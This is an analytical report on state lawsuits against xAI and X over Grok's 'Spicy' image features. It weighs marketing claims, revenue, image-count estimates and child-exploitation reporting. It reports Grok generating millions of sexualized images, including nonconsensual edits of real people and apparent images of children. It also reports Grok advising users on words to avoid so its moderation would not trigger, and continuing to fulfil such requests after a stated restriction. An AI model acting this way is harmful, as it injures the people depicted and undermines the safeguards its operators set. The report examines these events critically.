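| "spicy questions" | xAI | November 2023 | Text |
| "perfect companion" | xAI, in Apple's App Store | January 2025 | Text and still images |
| "Spicy" (the preset) | xAI | August 2025 | Text, still images and short videos |
| "built to produce nudity" | Virginia's lawyers | November 2026 | They are describing the August 2025 setting |

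Both 2023 slogans come from *Announcing Grok* (2023), the page xAI published on 3 November to introduce the chatbot. xAI wrote that Grok had "a bit of wit" and a rebellious streak, and advised people who hate humor not to use it. The company also said Grok would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems." Grok was then an early test version with two months of training.

xAI didn't define "spicy." Other chatbots of the period refused requests for sexual, violent or illegal material and tried to avoid taking political sides, so the word could have covered any of these. Musk's own example was about drugs. According to Fortune (2023), he posted a screenshot in which Grok answered a request for a cocaine recipe by pretending, sarcastically, to go and fetch one. He had also complained the previous December about the danger of training AI to be "woke."

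Journalists didn't take the slogan to be mainly about sex either. Fortune (2023) illustrated it with ChatGPT's refusal to answer questions about political bias. TechRadar's *Elon Musk's new AI chatbot will answer the 'spicy' questions* called humor the main difference between Grok and ChatGPT.

The Record reports that Virginia treats the "rebellious streak" line in xAI's 2023 announcement as an indication that executives were fully aware Grok could be used to make CSAM and NCII. The announcement can't support that inference, because xAI was describing the jokes of a program that couldn't generate images, and no reader could have learned from it what an image editor would do two years later.

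The slogans are better evidence of a sales strategy. From the start, xAI sold Grok as a chatbot that refused less than its rivals, and it kept naming features to match. Grok's default style in 2023 was "fun mode," which users could turn off. By January 2025 there was an "Unhinged Fun" mode, according to MediaPost's *xAI Launches Grok App, Teases 'Unhinged Mode'*. Spicy came later and changed what Grok would show, not just how it talked as the earlier modes had. Still, a customer who knew the brand would have understood all three names as offering something other companies wouldn't provide.

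A court could reasonably accept the 2023 slogans as background, but to show what xAI intended in 2025, the states need evidence from that year, such as design documents, test results or messages about what the preset was for.

*Grok Lawsuit Alleges xAI has Intentionally Capitalized on Sexually Explicit, Non-Consensual AI Deepfakes* describes a class action in which private plaintiffs quoted the slogans about both a "rebellious streak" and "spicy" questions before the states did.

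### Did the company call Grok a "companion"?

In its App Store description, xAI called Grok "the perfect companion for those seeking an AI-powered assistant." The sentence before that calls Grok a "copilot," and the passage is about looking things up. Nothing in it suggests romance or sex. iClarified's *X Releases Grok AI App for iPhone and iPad* (2025) quotes the same text on 9 January 2025, when the iPhone app came out in the United States.

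The description of xAI as marketing "a companion with a rebellious streak" therefore combines two texts written 14 months apart. The "rebellious streak" comes from the 2023 announcement, which introduced Grok as "an AI," and "companion" comes from the App Store text, which presented a well-behaved helper. An undated help page on which X calls Grok an assistant with "a dash of rebellion" may be the closest the company came to combining the two.

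xAI later gave "companion" a second meaning. In a newer App Store listing, it calls Grok a "personal AI assistant" and invites people to have "fun conversations with AI Companions," which are animated characters listed separately from Imagine. Neither Rankin nor The Record mentions them in reporting on the lawsuits, so that reporting gives no reason to read "companion" in this case as a reference to the characters.

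### How the company sold Grok Imagine

Virginia's phrase "built to produce nudity" probably describes the Spicy preset accurately. In the first press tests, Spicy produced nudity that the testers hadn't asked for, and presets are designed to produce a particular effect. But adults may generally make and view nude images of invented adults, and the City of Baltimore notes that xAI's acceptable use policy had banned pornographic depictions of real people's likenesses since January 2025. The states need to show that the companies promoted a tool for undressing real people, or promoted Spicy knowing that people would use it that way.

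The App Store listing for xAI's Grok gave parents little indication of its sexual features. After Imagine launched, the listing described it as a "super fast, groundbreaking" way to generate images and video. The app was rated for ages 12 and up, and the headline called Grok the "World's Smartest AI Advisor." A later version also advertised photo editing, such as removing objects and changing the scenery. xAI advertised the sexual features mainly through the word "Spicy" on the button, which users would see after installing the app.

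The consumer groups that called for an investigation in August 2025 also objected to the promotion. The Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), dated 14 August, was sent to attorneys general and federal authorities. The federation's press release the next day, *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Elon Musk's Grok AI Tool* (2025), accused xAI of promoting NCII as well as creating it. The release also said that "all users" could make nude videos from Grok's images. If the groups meant this literally, the free version of Imagine included Spicy within days of its launch, and xAI was using the setting to attract the general public, not just to reward subscribers.

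Virginia alleges that Musk led a decision to set Grok apart with sexual content while the rest of the industry was worrying about CSAM and NCII, according to The Record. Oregon likewise alleges that Spicy was part of a broader effort to distinguish Grok from its competitors and attract users, Silverman reports. The Record quotes no internal message or witness to support Virginia's claim about Musk, so for now the public evidence for it is what the company released and what Musk posted.

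According to Baltimore's lawyers, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December 2025, as the trend of asking Grok to put people in bikinis spread on X. He also shared one of a SpaceX rocket topped with a woman's undressed body. He commented "Perfect" on his own picture and replied to others with laughing emojis. The city argues that a post like this, from the owner of both companies to tens of millions of followers, worked as marketing.

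The city's lawyers also argue that the post had an enormous effect. Citing New York Times reporting, they say that people used Grok to generate about 300,000 images in the nine days before the post and nearly 600,000 a day after it. That is roughly an eighteenfold increase from the earlier average of about 33,000 a day.

Musk can't have caused all of that. The trend had started before he joined in, and X had just given users an easy way to edit each other's photos, which would have raised the numbers whatever he posted. The city's lawyers also attribute about 3 million sexualized images to the eleven days "after Musk's post," but the estimate they cite starts on 29 December, two days before the post.

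The post is more useful as evidence of what Musk knew. By New Year's Eve he had seen people using Grok to put others in bikinis, and he treated it as a joke. In his defense, he was sharing a picture of himself, which raises no consent problem, and a bikini isn't nudity. But a user who saw the site's owner joking about it was unlikely to conclude that the company disapproved.

Baltimore's other evidence about marketing may not come from xAI, which is a serious weakness. The city's lawyers quote what they call the defendants' "public-facing marketing" for Spicy Mode, including an assurance that the mode "does not support uploading photos of real people." Their footnote cites a page on grok-imagine.art. xAI's sites are x.ai and grok.com, and unofficial sites often borrow the name of a popular AI product. Unless the city can show that xAI ran or approved the page, it can't hold the company to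 anything written there. Virginia and Oregon would have the same problem if they relied on it.

### How far behind was Grok?

Grok was very far behind ChatGPT and Gemini, by the companies' own figures. On 4 August 2025, the day Grok Imagine launched, OpenAI said that ChatGPT was about to reach 700 million weekly users. Google had said in July that its Gemini app had more than 450 million monthly users. By October, before X users got the new editing tools, OpenAI was reporting 800 million weekly users and Google 650 million monthly users.

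The best figure for Grok comes from the SpaceX filings that Oregon cites. According to Silverman, about 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features as of 31 March 2026, after the free release of Imagine, the new editing tools and three months of worldwide publicity. Grok still had only about a quarter of the users Gemini had reported the previous summer. ChatGPT's lead was larger than the figures show, because its weekly count leaves out people who use it only once or twice a month.

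No plausible difference in how companies define an active user would close a gap this wide. Definitions do vary, and Grok's total may include people who only tapped a Grok button under a post on X.

Oregon cites 550 million monthly users for X and Grok together. That figure is a reasonable measure of how many people might come across a Grok image on X, but it overstates Grok's own popularity, since only about a fifth as many people were using Grok's AI features.

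### Did sexual images bring in "tens of millions of new users"?

Virginia's lawyers wrote that the company stripped out safeguards "to push" Grok to tens of millions of new users. This is a claim about purpose, which Virginia could prove without showing that the growth happened. The Record's report that easy nudes made Grok's user base explode in December 2025 does need numbers to support it, because it is a claim about results and their cause.

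The March 2026 total can't show a trend because it covers only one date, but it does make Virginia's number plausible. If Grok had gained at least 20 million users since the autumn, it would have started from 97 million or fewer, which is quite possible for a chatbot so far behind the leaders. The total is also consistent with hardly any growth. To settle this, Virginia needs Grok's monthly user counts from before August 2025 onward, all measured the same way. SpaceXSI presumably has these counts and would have to produce them if the case goes ahead and the court orders it.

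Even a steep rise could have several causes. xAI had been making Grok easier to get for a year before the scandal. In December 2024 it began letting people who didn't subscribe to X send Grok up to ten messages every two hours, according to MediaPost, and this free version included an improved image generator. A month later it released a free app in the United States, Australia and India that didn't require an X account. Both changes came well before Spicy, and each probably added users.

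Spicy's effect on Grok's user numbers is especially hard to isolate in August 2025. By Baltimore's account, xAI made Imagine free to everyone about three days after launching it. Some people surely came for Spicy, but others would have come for a free video generator, which was still a novelty.

In December, people already on X began seeing the new editing tools. Someone who had ignored Grok for two years could become a Grok user by tagging it once under a friend's photo to make a harmless or cruel joke. This would raise Grok's user count without bringing anyone new to X. Baltimore's lawyers say X executives publicly celebrated record engagement in early January, but engagement measures how much people do on the site, and the scandal could have raised it because it was both big news and a public argument.

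X's decision in January to limit image-making to paying users offers a rough test of whether a large share of the new users had come for free sexual images. If so, their numbers on X should have dropped sharply within days. But a drop on X would not prove that they had left Grok, because Baltimore says similar tools remained available in the app and on the website. Virginia would need separate figures for X, the app and the website.

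Records of what new users first asked Grok to do would be even better evidence. Virginia's account of the growth would be hard to dispute if most people who tried Grok for the first time in late December began by asking it to undress someone. If most began with a question or an ordinary picture, the state would have to rely on what the company intended. SpaceXSI has not publicly given its own explanation. Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026) reports that the company's statement on the day of the lawsuits "didn't directly address" them. The published quotations from that statement discuss safeguards and "bad actors," not the slogans, Musk's posts or Grok's growth.

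## How does Virginia say the companies made money from it?

Virginia's lawyers say the companies used sexual content to win users from rival chatbots, and that from January 2026 they charged for image tools that people were using to undress others. X did put part of Grok's image generation behind a subscription that month. Nobody has published how much this earned, and no public evidence ties any particular revenue to sexual images.

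### The allegation

In a passage quoted by The Record, Virginia's lawyers write that Musk and his colleagues "saw a market opportunity for more profits." They say the opportunity was to make money from the sexual content that set Grok apart.

The lawyers say people kept making nonconsensual images after X limited image generation and editing to paying users, and that the change "simply made that generation profitable," according to Rankin. Claims Journal reports the claim more mildly, saying the limit allowed the company to profit from the images.

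The milder version of the claim is easier to defend because X charges a flat fee. An existing subscriber who made a hundred images paid nothing extra, while the company paid for the computing each time. The company gained only from people who subscribed, or kept a subscription, because they wanted the image tools.

### The limit of 9 January

On 9 January 2026, Grok began telling non-paying X users who tagged it with an image request that the feature was for subscribers and that they could subscribe to unlock it. This helps Virginia's case because the refusal also promoted paid subscriptions.

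The limit was much narrower than it seemed because it applied only to the @grok account's public replies. People who didn't pay could still use the "edit image" button on X and Grok's separate app and website.

X's standard subscription, Premium, cost $8 a month or $84 a year in the United States, so a user whose request Grok had refused could get the feature back for $8. Premium+ cost $40 a month, and SuperGrok, which xAI sold separately, cost $30. Tom's Guide lists Premium+ at $84 a year, but that seems to be the price of ordinary Premium.

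A spokesman for British prime minister Keir Starmer said X had turned a tool for making unlawful images into a premium service, much the same criticism that Virginia made ten months later. A European Commission spokesman said it made no difference whether users paid to make such images. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January.

Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so on 11 January, both after X had started charging. Rankin reverses this order by describing the limit as a response to events including these bans. US lawmakers also demanded that Apple and Google remove X and Grok from their app stores, according to The Jerusalem Post. Removal would have hurt the companies financially because new users would have lost the usual way to install the apps.

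On 14 January, X announced a stronger restriction. It said the @grok account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. It also said it would block the generation of such images "where it's illegal," which leaves out places with no such law. Only subscribers could still make images through @grok, as before.

### Was it a safeguard or a sale?

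X defended the subscription requirement as a way to hold people accountable. A subscriber has usually given a name and card number to a payment company, so police can trace that person more easily than someone with a throwaway account. Oregon says most of xAI's reports to the national child-exploitation tip line lacked information investigators needed, and the requirement might have helped with that. It also took the quickest public method away from most of the people who had it, because most X users don't pay.

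The announcement of 14 January also helps the company's case. Five days after adopting the limit, X told its paying customers that they couldn't undress strangers either. It would be unlikely to have done that if it had adopted the limit mainly to sell that ability.

But a payment record helps only after somebody has made an image, someone else has reported it and an investigator has asked for the records. By then, the person in the photo has already been harmed. On 14 January, X said it was switching off the editing of real people's photos for everyone, which it could have done on 9 January. In the days between, subscribers could still ask @grok for images that were blocked for other users.

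Virginia also disputes how well the later restriction worked. Besides the gap it alleges in the app and website, the state's investigators found that Grok advised users to avoid the words that triggered its moderation, according to Claims Journal. Reuters reporters found in February that Grok still generated sexualized images of people even when told they had not consented.

On 23 January, the attorneys general acknowledged an apparent fall in sexualized images. The North Carolina Department of Justice said the fall followed measures xAI had taken "in the past week." That timing fits the 14 January restriction better than the subscription limit, which was already two weeks old.

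Virginia has strong support for its claim that the limit left the harmful function available to people who paid. It has much less public evidence that X chose the limit to profit. X may simply have chosen a restriction it could impose quickly while keeping the feature.

### Who paid before January?

Spicy began as a feature for subscribers, although Virginia's phrase "made that generation profitable" could suggest that the images had brought in no money before.

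| Date | Tool | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | Grok Imagine, including Spicy | SuperGrok and Premium+ subscribers |
| About 7 August 2025 | Grok Imagine, possibly including Spicy | Everyone, by Baltimore's account |
| December 2025 | Photo editing on X | Every X user |
| 9 January 2026 | Image replies from @grok on X | Paying subscribers |
| 9 January 2026 | "Edit image" button, Grok app and website | Still open to users who didn't pay |

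For the first three days after launch, users had to buy one of the more expensive subscriptions to use Spicy. This is in some ways better evidence of a plan to sell sexual content than the January limit, because xAI was offering a new feature to attract subscribers, not responding to a scandal.

Yet the company soon made Grok Imagine free. If it had expected to earn most of its money from subscriptions, it probably would have kept the tool limited to subscribers for longer. The free release fits better with Virginia's other claim, that the companies wanted users.

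### Where could the money have come from?

Subscriptions are the most direct source of revenue. To measure the gain, Virginia would need daily sign-up numbers from around 9 January and, preferably, the number of people who subscribed through the link in Grok's refusal message. X should be able to determine the second number.

SpaceX's published results are too broad to show how much spicy mode earned. Revenue in its AI business was $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 247 percent from a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Of that, $1.6 billion came from cloud services, which other companies pay for to use SpaceX's computers. The remaining $960 million or so probably includes X's advertising and subscriptions, because SpaceX's other two divisions are rockets and satellite internet.

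Even if the companies succeeded in selling sexual images, the revenue could be too small to notice in a total that size. If 100,000 people had bought Premium for the image tools, they would have paid about $800,000 a month, or $2.4 million a quarter, which is about 0.25 percent of the $960 million.

The AI business also had an operating loss of $1.26 billion that quarter. The images could still have made money, since one feature can be profitable even when the whole business isn't. To show that, Virginia would have to compare the feature's revenue with its running costs. The state has used the word "profitable" but hasn't published either number.

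**Advertising** could have made X money even from users who never paid. When users spend more time on the site, X can show them more ads. The City of Baltimore says X executives celebrated record engagement in early January, but no public data shows that ad revenue also rose.

Advertisers may well have spent less on X. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for prospective investors dated 1 June, warned that offensive content on X could drive users away and reduce subscription revenue. It added that advertisers generally have no long-term commitments and may cut their spending. These are standard warnings and don't show that advertisers left in January, but they explain why more activity on X didn't necessarily mean more profit.

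**A higher company value** is the largest possible gain and the hardest to trace. Investors may pay more for a company with a fast-growing audience, even if it loses money. On 6 January 2026, during the outcry, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. It would be wrong to attribute that money to the images, because investors normally negotiate for weeks before closing such a deal, and the surge on X was only about a week old.

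SpaceX then bought xAI, effective 2 February. The price is poor evidence of what Grok's users were worth because Musk controlled both companies, which SpaceX's filing describes as "entities under common control."

The best place to look for such a gain is SpaceX's 2026 stock market listing, when outside investors valued the combined company. SpaceX gave them user figures for Grok and X, but its *S-1* (2026) also presented xAI as a partner for its rockets and satellites, which could put enormous amounts of AI computing into orbit. Cory Johnson, a market strategist quoted in Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026), said the offering was about "hopes and dreams" and that SpaceX had computing capacity to rent out because Grok had not impressed. If he is right, investors were paying for much more than Grok's popularity, and any part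 of the price due to sexual images would be nearly impossible to isolate.

### What SpaceX told investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose risks to their business. SpaceX listed spicy mode as one of these risks in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 20 May before its first public sale of shares. According to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*, the company wrote that Grok had modes "designed to generate more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs" and gave two examples, "Spicy" Imagine Mode and "Unhinged" Voice Mode.

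The wording helps Virginia a little. SpaceX acknowledged that it had designed Spicy to be less restrained, and it used the present tense four months after the outcry. But the quoted sentence mentions neither nudity nor real people, so it is much weaker than Virginia's claim that the mode was "built to produce nudity." Lawyers also tend to list many risks, because shareholders can sue over one the company left out.

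SpaceX had already connected Grok's images with possible financial losses. In April, The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) covered an earlier filing in which the company said regulators' inquiries could lead to lawsuits and "loss of access to certain markets." The company added that this had happened before, and may have meant the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia. Virginia's account of the profits leaves out these potential costs.

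Zeff and Dave (2026), in *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, reported that SpaceX had set aside $530 million for lawsuits as of December 2025, only partly for complaints about sexualized images. Grok's share may have been small, since the main surge of images began in the last days of that month. The sum could also cover older disputes unrelated to Grok, because SpaceX had restated its accounts to include xAI and X from before it bought them.

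By August, the reserve was $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). SpaceX described the losses as "probable and reasonably estimable," the usual accounting test for setting money aside. *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) lists privacy cases and patent disputes alongside Grok's deepfakes. The reserve could have shrunk because SpaceX paid some claims or lowered its estimates.

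Neither sum measures what SpaceX earned from spicy mode, and a reserve isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The sums are also small for SpaceX. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter lists $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, about 145 times the August reserve.

That quarterly report is probably also the October filing in which, according to Stanciuc, the company told investors that Virginia was considering legal action. SpaceX announced its third-quarter results on 20 October, according to ABC News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% as AI business grows* (2026), about five weeks before the state sued. The lawsuit therefore did not surprise SpaceX, but the disclosure isn't evidence that the company expected to lose, because companies often disclose a threatened lawsuit before they can estimate its cost.

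## How many sexual images did Grok make, and how sure are the figures?

Grok posted about 3 million sexualized images on X in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that campaigns against online abuse. Both states cite this estimate. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported a separate count for The New York Times of at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women alone, so the general scale is hard to dispute. The number for children is much less certain. Neither count covers images people made privately in Grok's app and on its website.

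### How CCDH got to 3 million

CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok had posted publicly on X, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The images date from 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026. X gave users its new photo-editing feature on the first of those days, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classified 12,995 of the 20,000, or 65 percent, as sexualized. CCDH classified 101, or 0.5 percent, as sexualized images that likely showed children.

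Each image in CCDH's sample represented about 231 on X, so CCDH multiplied its counts by that number to estimate 3,002,712 sexualized images, including 23,338 of children. These estimates are far less precise than they look.

The definition covered photorealistic pictures of a person in a sexual position or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Images with sexual fluids also counted. This definition is broad enough to include ordinary beach pictures as well as most of the images that caused the outcry in January.

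Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) reports that CCDH did most of the sorting with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, which had an F1 score of 95 percent. F1 combines the share of flagged images that belong in the category with the share of images in the category that the model finds. People then checked the images of children. CCDH also estimated that Grok had made about 9,900 cartoon images of children, which it did not include in the 23,000.

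The rates that Oregon cites are averages over eleven days. Three million images in 15,840 minutes is about 190 a minute, and 23,338 images in 950,400 seconds is one every 41 seconds. Grok's output rose steeply after Musk's bikini post on 31 December.

The Record's report on the lawsuits gets two details wrong. It gives the period as eight days, which would mean about 260 images a minute, and calls the group the "Center for Countering Digital Harm." Engadget ends the period on 9 January, which would make it twelve days. Oregon's complaint, as Silverman reports it, gives the dates as 29 December to 8 January, which is eleven days counting both ends.

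### How far off could the estimate be?

The share found in a random sample can differ from the true share by chance. The usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share found and n is the number of images sampled. For 65 percent of 20,000 images, the margin is about 0.7 percentage points either way, or about 30,000 images in the total. Allowing only for this sampling error, the total would be between 2.97 and 3.03 million.

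The estimate for children depends on only 101 images. The same formula gives a margin of about 20 images, or a fifth, either way, so the estimate ranges from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Classification errors probably matter more than sampling error. With an F1 score of 95 percent, a classifier's mistakes add up to about a tenth of the images it correctly flags. The true total would be about 2.7 million if all of those mistakes were false alarms, and about 3.3 million if they were all misses. That range is ten times as wide as the one from sampling, and it holds only if the classifier did as well on the real sample as it had in testing.

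Checking the images of children by hand can remove those the software flagged by mistake, but it can't find those the software missed. The reviewers also had to guess ages, and nobody can reliably tell a 17-year-old girl from a 19-year-old woman in an AI-altered picture.

### How do other counts compare?

Several others were counting at about the same time. Bouchaud (2026) led one effort for the research group AI Forensics, published as *Grok Unleashed*. Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh tracked Grok's account for 24 hours, as Bloomberg reported in *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, produced an estimate quoted in Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, a later study by Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), covers February and March and uses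 a much stricter test.

| Count | Period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of anyone, including in swimwear | 65% of images, or about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 images |
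| Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Copyleaks, in Indicator | 31 December | Nonconsensual sexualized images | About one a minute |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Requests for intimate images of real people that Grok fulfilled | About 3% of 50,041 conversations |

The Times count matters most because Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was still pending in January 2026. The company could call CCDH biased, but that would not explain why the Times also found so many sexual images.

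Conger and colleagues got the total number of images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. Their 41 percent counts only sexualized images of women, which partly explains why it is lower than CCDH's 65 percent. Bouchaud found that 81 percent of the people in minimal attire were women. If the same was true of CCDH's sexualized images, about 53 percent of its sample would be sexualized images of women. The remaining gap could easily come from a stricter definition of sexual content, and the Times called its own estimate conservative.

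The Times figures also suggest a fourteenfold increase after Musk's post, smaller than the eighteenfold increase Baltimore's lawyers describe. Grok made more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from the post, or about 490,000 a day.

Oh's hourly figure equals about 112 images a minute, again lower than CCDH's average but of the same order of magnitude. Indicator mistakenly reports her 6,700 images an hour as the total for 24 hours, which makes that total 24 times too low. The much smaller Copyleaks figure covers only images that the company observed on one day, when the trend was just beginning to spread, and judged nonconsensual.

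The counts of images of children differ more widely. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini model to pick out people who looked 18 or younger, about 2 percent of the images, and then found by hand 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire. CCDH found 101 in a sample of the same size. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that wide. Bouchaud's period was mostly before the surge, and "minimal attire" leaves out some images that CCDH would have counted, such as a clothed child in a sexual pose. If Bouchaud's rate had held for all 4.6 million images, the total would be about 7,000, compared with CCDH's best estimate of 23,000, so "thousands" is a safe description of the number of images of children.

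### How many were of real people who hadn't agreed?

CCDH's study can't establish how many sexual images Grok made. The group didn't look at users' prompts, as Engadget points out, so it counted both altered photos of strangers and pictures of invented women in swimsuits. Its method also couldn't distinguish photos that Grok had made sexual from those that already showed someone in a bikini.

Most of the images probably started with someone else's post. Bouchaud found that 95 percent of messages to @grok were replies, and that 97.5 percent of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. But those figures cover all messages to @grok, including requests to check facts.

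Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology examined consent more directly. They collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok and kept those in which it had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to ask for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok seemed to comply. A human reviewer checked all of them and rejected 42 percent, leaving 1,526. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Most of the remaining 1,469 are very likely nonconsensual, but the researchers could not verify anyone's identity.

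CCDH's figure of 65 percent could still be right even though the Delft team found only 3 percent, because X had limited what @grok would do by then and the Delft team required an explicit request as well as a sexualized result. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026) found that the share of images with people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10 percent by 13 and 14 January. That was around the time X announced its stronger restriction, so either X had begun applying it earlier or the subscription limit had already driven away many of the people making such requests.

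The Delft figure is useful to the states because, unlike CCDH's, it shows Grok still fulfilling these requests on X more than a month after the company said it had stopped them. It also gives the company some support for blaming "bad actors," because nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases. But most of the 839 users involved appeared only once.

Image counts don't measure the number of victims either. The Record reports that Jones and Rayfield said millions of people were victimized, but one person can appear in many pictures. Bouchaud, for example, describes a teenager's post under which users had Grok repeatedly alter her photo in degrading ways.

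Nor does the 3 million measure use of the Spicy setting, since CCDH studied only images that @grok posted.

Almost nothing is known about the images Grok made outside X. Musk said in January that people had generated 5.5 billion images in 30 days with Grok's text-to-image feature, according to San Antonio Express-News' *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). At that rate, Grok would make about 2 billion images in eleven days, and CCDH's 4.6 million would be about one in 440 of them. Musk was promoting the product, and his 30 days don't match CCDH's period exactly. But even if he exaggerated tenfold, the public posts were a small part of what Grok made. Nobody outside the company can say how many of the other images were sexual.

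### Were the images of children still online?

On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible on X, according to *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* (Gilmour, 2026). They included a schoolgirl's selfie that Grok had changed to show her in a bikini. The "nearly 30 percent" in Oregon's case comes from this count. If the same share held for all of the estimated 23,338 images of children, about 6,700 were still accessible.

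The Record and Silverman both say that the images remained available a week or more after CCDH had flagged or identified them. The dates show only that by 15 January every image had been posted at least a week earlier, since the last ones in the sample went up on 8 January. Published accounts of the study don't give the date CCDH identified each image or make clear whether it had reported them to X by then. This matters because leaving up a reported image is worse than failing to find an unreported one.

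The other 72 images may still have been online. Engadget reports that people could open images through their direct web addresses after the posts disappeared. It is unclear who took the posts down, since users can delete their own.

X already had a poor record of removing nonconsensual sexual content. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier audit by Qiwei and colleagues (2024), in which X removed none of this content within three weeks when it was reported as nonconsensual, but removed it quickly after copyright complaints.

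### What do the CyberTipline reports add?

US law requires online companies to report suspected child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) makes the reports available to police. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to its *The work never stops* (2026). xAI's total of more than 135,000 was about 0.6 percent of these.

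The total of 135,000 xAI reports comes from data that NCMEC gave to Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. It covers 2025 alone, according to the committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). NCMEC said more than 90 percent of xAI's reports were originally "inactionable," so Oregon's "fewer than 13,500" is probably the remaining tenth of that total, not a separate count.

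xAI later resubmitted all its past reports with more information, including locations, which makes the word "initially" in Oregon's complaint important.

NCMEC and xAI describe that correction differently. NCMEC said it met with xAI's staff and "ultimately was forced to escalate the situation to X Corp." Fernández (2026), xAI's head of government affairs for the Americas, wrote to Grassley that the company had "promptly arranged a live meeting" after receiving the feedback. He said xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users by 10 January 2026 and that every report since the start of the year had included the fuller information. NCMEC agreed that xAI's reporting had improved.

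The rise from 116,850 reports in December to 220,234 in January is harder to interpret because the figures combine reports from xAI and X Corp. Fernández wrote that xAI had filed just over 127,000 reports in 2026 by 22 April. Even if xAI had filed all of them in January, X Corp. would still account for about 93,000 of that month's reports, many of which may have had nothing to do with Grok.

The resubmitted reports could also have raised the January total. If NCMEC counted them as new and xAI sent most of them in the first ten days of the month, they could explain a quarter of the increase, assuming one report per user, and more if some users had several. Neither xAI nor NCMEC has said publicly how resubmitted reports are counted in the monthly totals.

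Report totals can be badly misleading. Amazon filed more than a million reports in 2025, then reviewed them and found that 99.6 percent were false positives, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire*. A change in the law can also make totals misleading. Reports of child sex trafficking rose from 5,976 in the first half of one year to 62,891 in the first half of the next, after Congress required companies to report it, according to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake-up call*.

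A report marked as involving AI may not concern an image that AI made. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies use the "Generative AI" box on NCMEC's form in different ways. NCMEC linked 1.5 million reports to generative AI in 2025 but identified only a little over 7,000 as cases of users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material.

The January increase probably reflects both more abuse and better detection. Grok's public image output had just grown fourteenfold and included sexualized pictures of children, so there was more to report. Regulators and the press had also given the companies strong reasons to search more thoroughly. Oregon could distinguish the two causes using the companies' records, if they show how many reports concerned images made by Grok, how many of those reports were confirmed by reviewers, and how many images the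 companies scanned each month.

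## Why do the states call this consumer deception, and how could the companies defend themselves?

Virginia and Oregon say that X and xAI promised to protect people from nonconsensual sexual images but didn't. The easiest promise to test is X's announcement on 14 January 2026 that the @grok account could no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. Researchers later found the account still fulfilling requests for intimate images of real people. In public, the companies have blamed users. They could also argue that their rules were never guarantees, that federal law shields them from liability for what users do, or that the states are restricting speech.

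### How a feature becomes a consumer case

Both lawsuits rely on consumer protection acts rather than laws about AI. These acts bar a business from misstating what it sells and, in some circumstances, from hiding a serious problem it knows about. For example, if a company sells a baby monitor as "encrypted" and strangers can watch the video, a state can sue the company over that claim without catching the strangers.

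Most of the customers Virginia describes as deceived did not make the images. According to the Virginia Attorney General's office, Jones said the suit seeks justice for "the millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X," and that the company had misled them with "false reassurances" about the safety of their data and images. On this theory, people posted photos on X partly because they trusted its rules.

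The consumer deception theory fits some victims badly. A girl whose classmate uploads her school photo to the Grok app may never have opened X or read its rules. She may have suffered more than anyone who did, but nobody deceived her about a product, so her lawsuit would have to rest mainly on other grounds, such as privacy or defective design.

### The claims in each state

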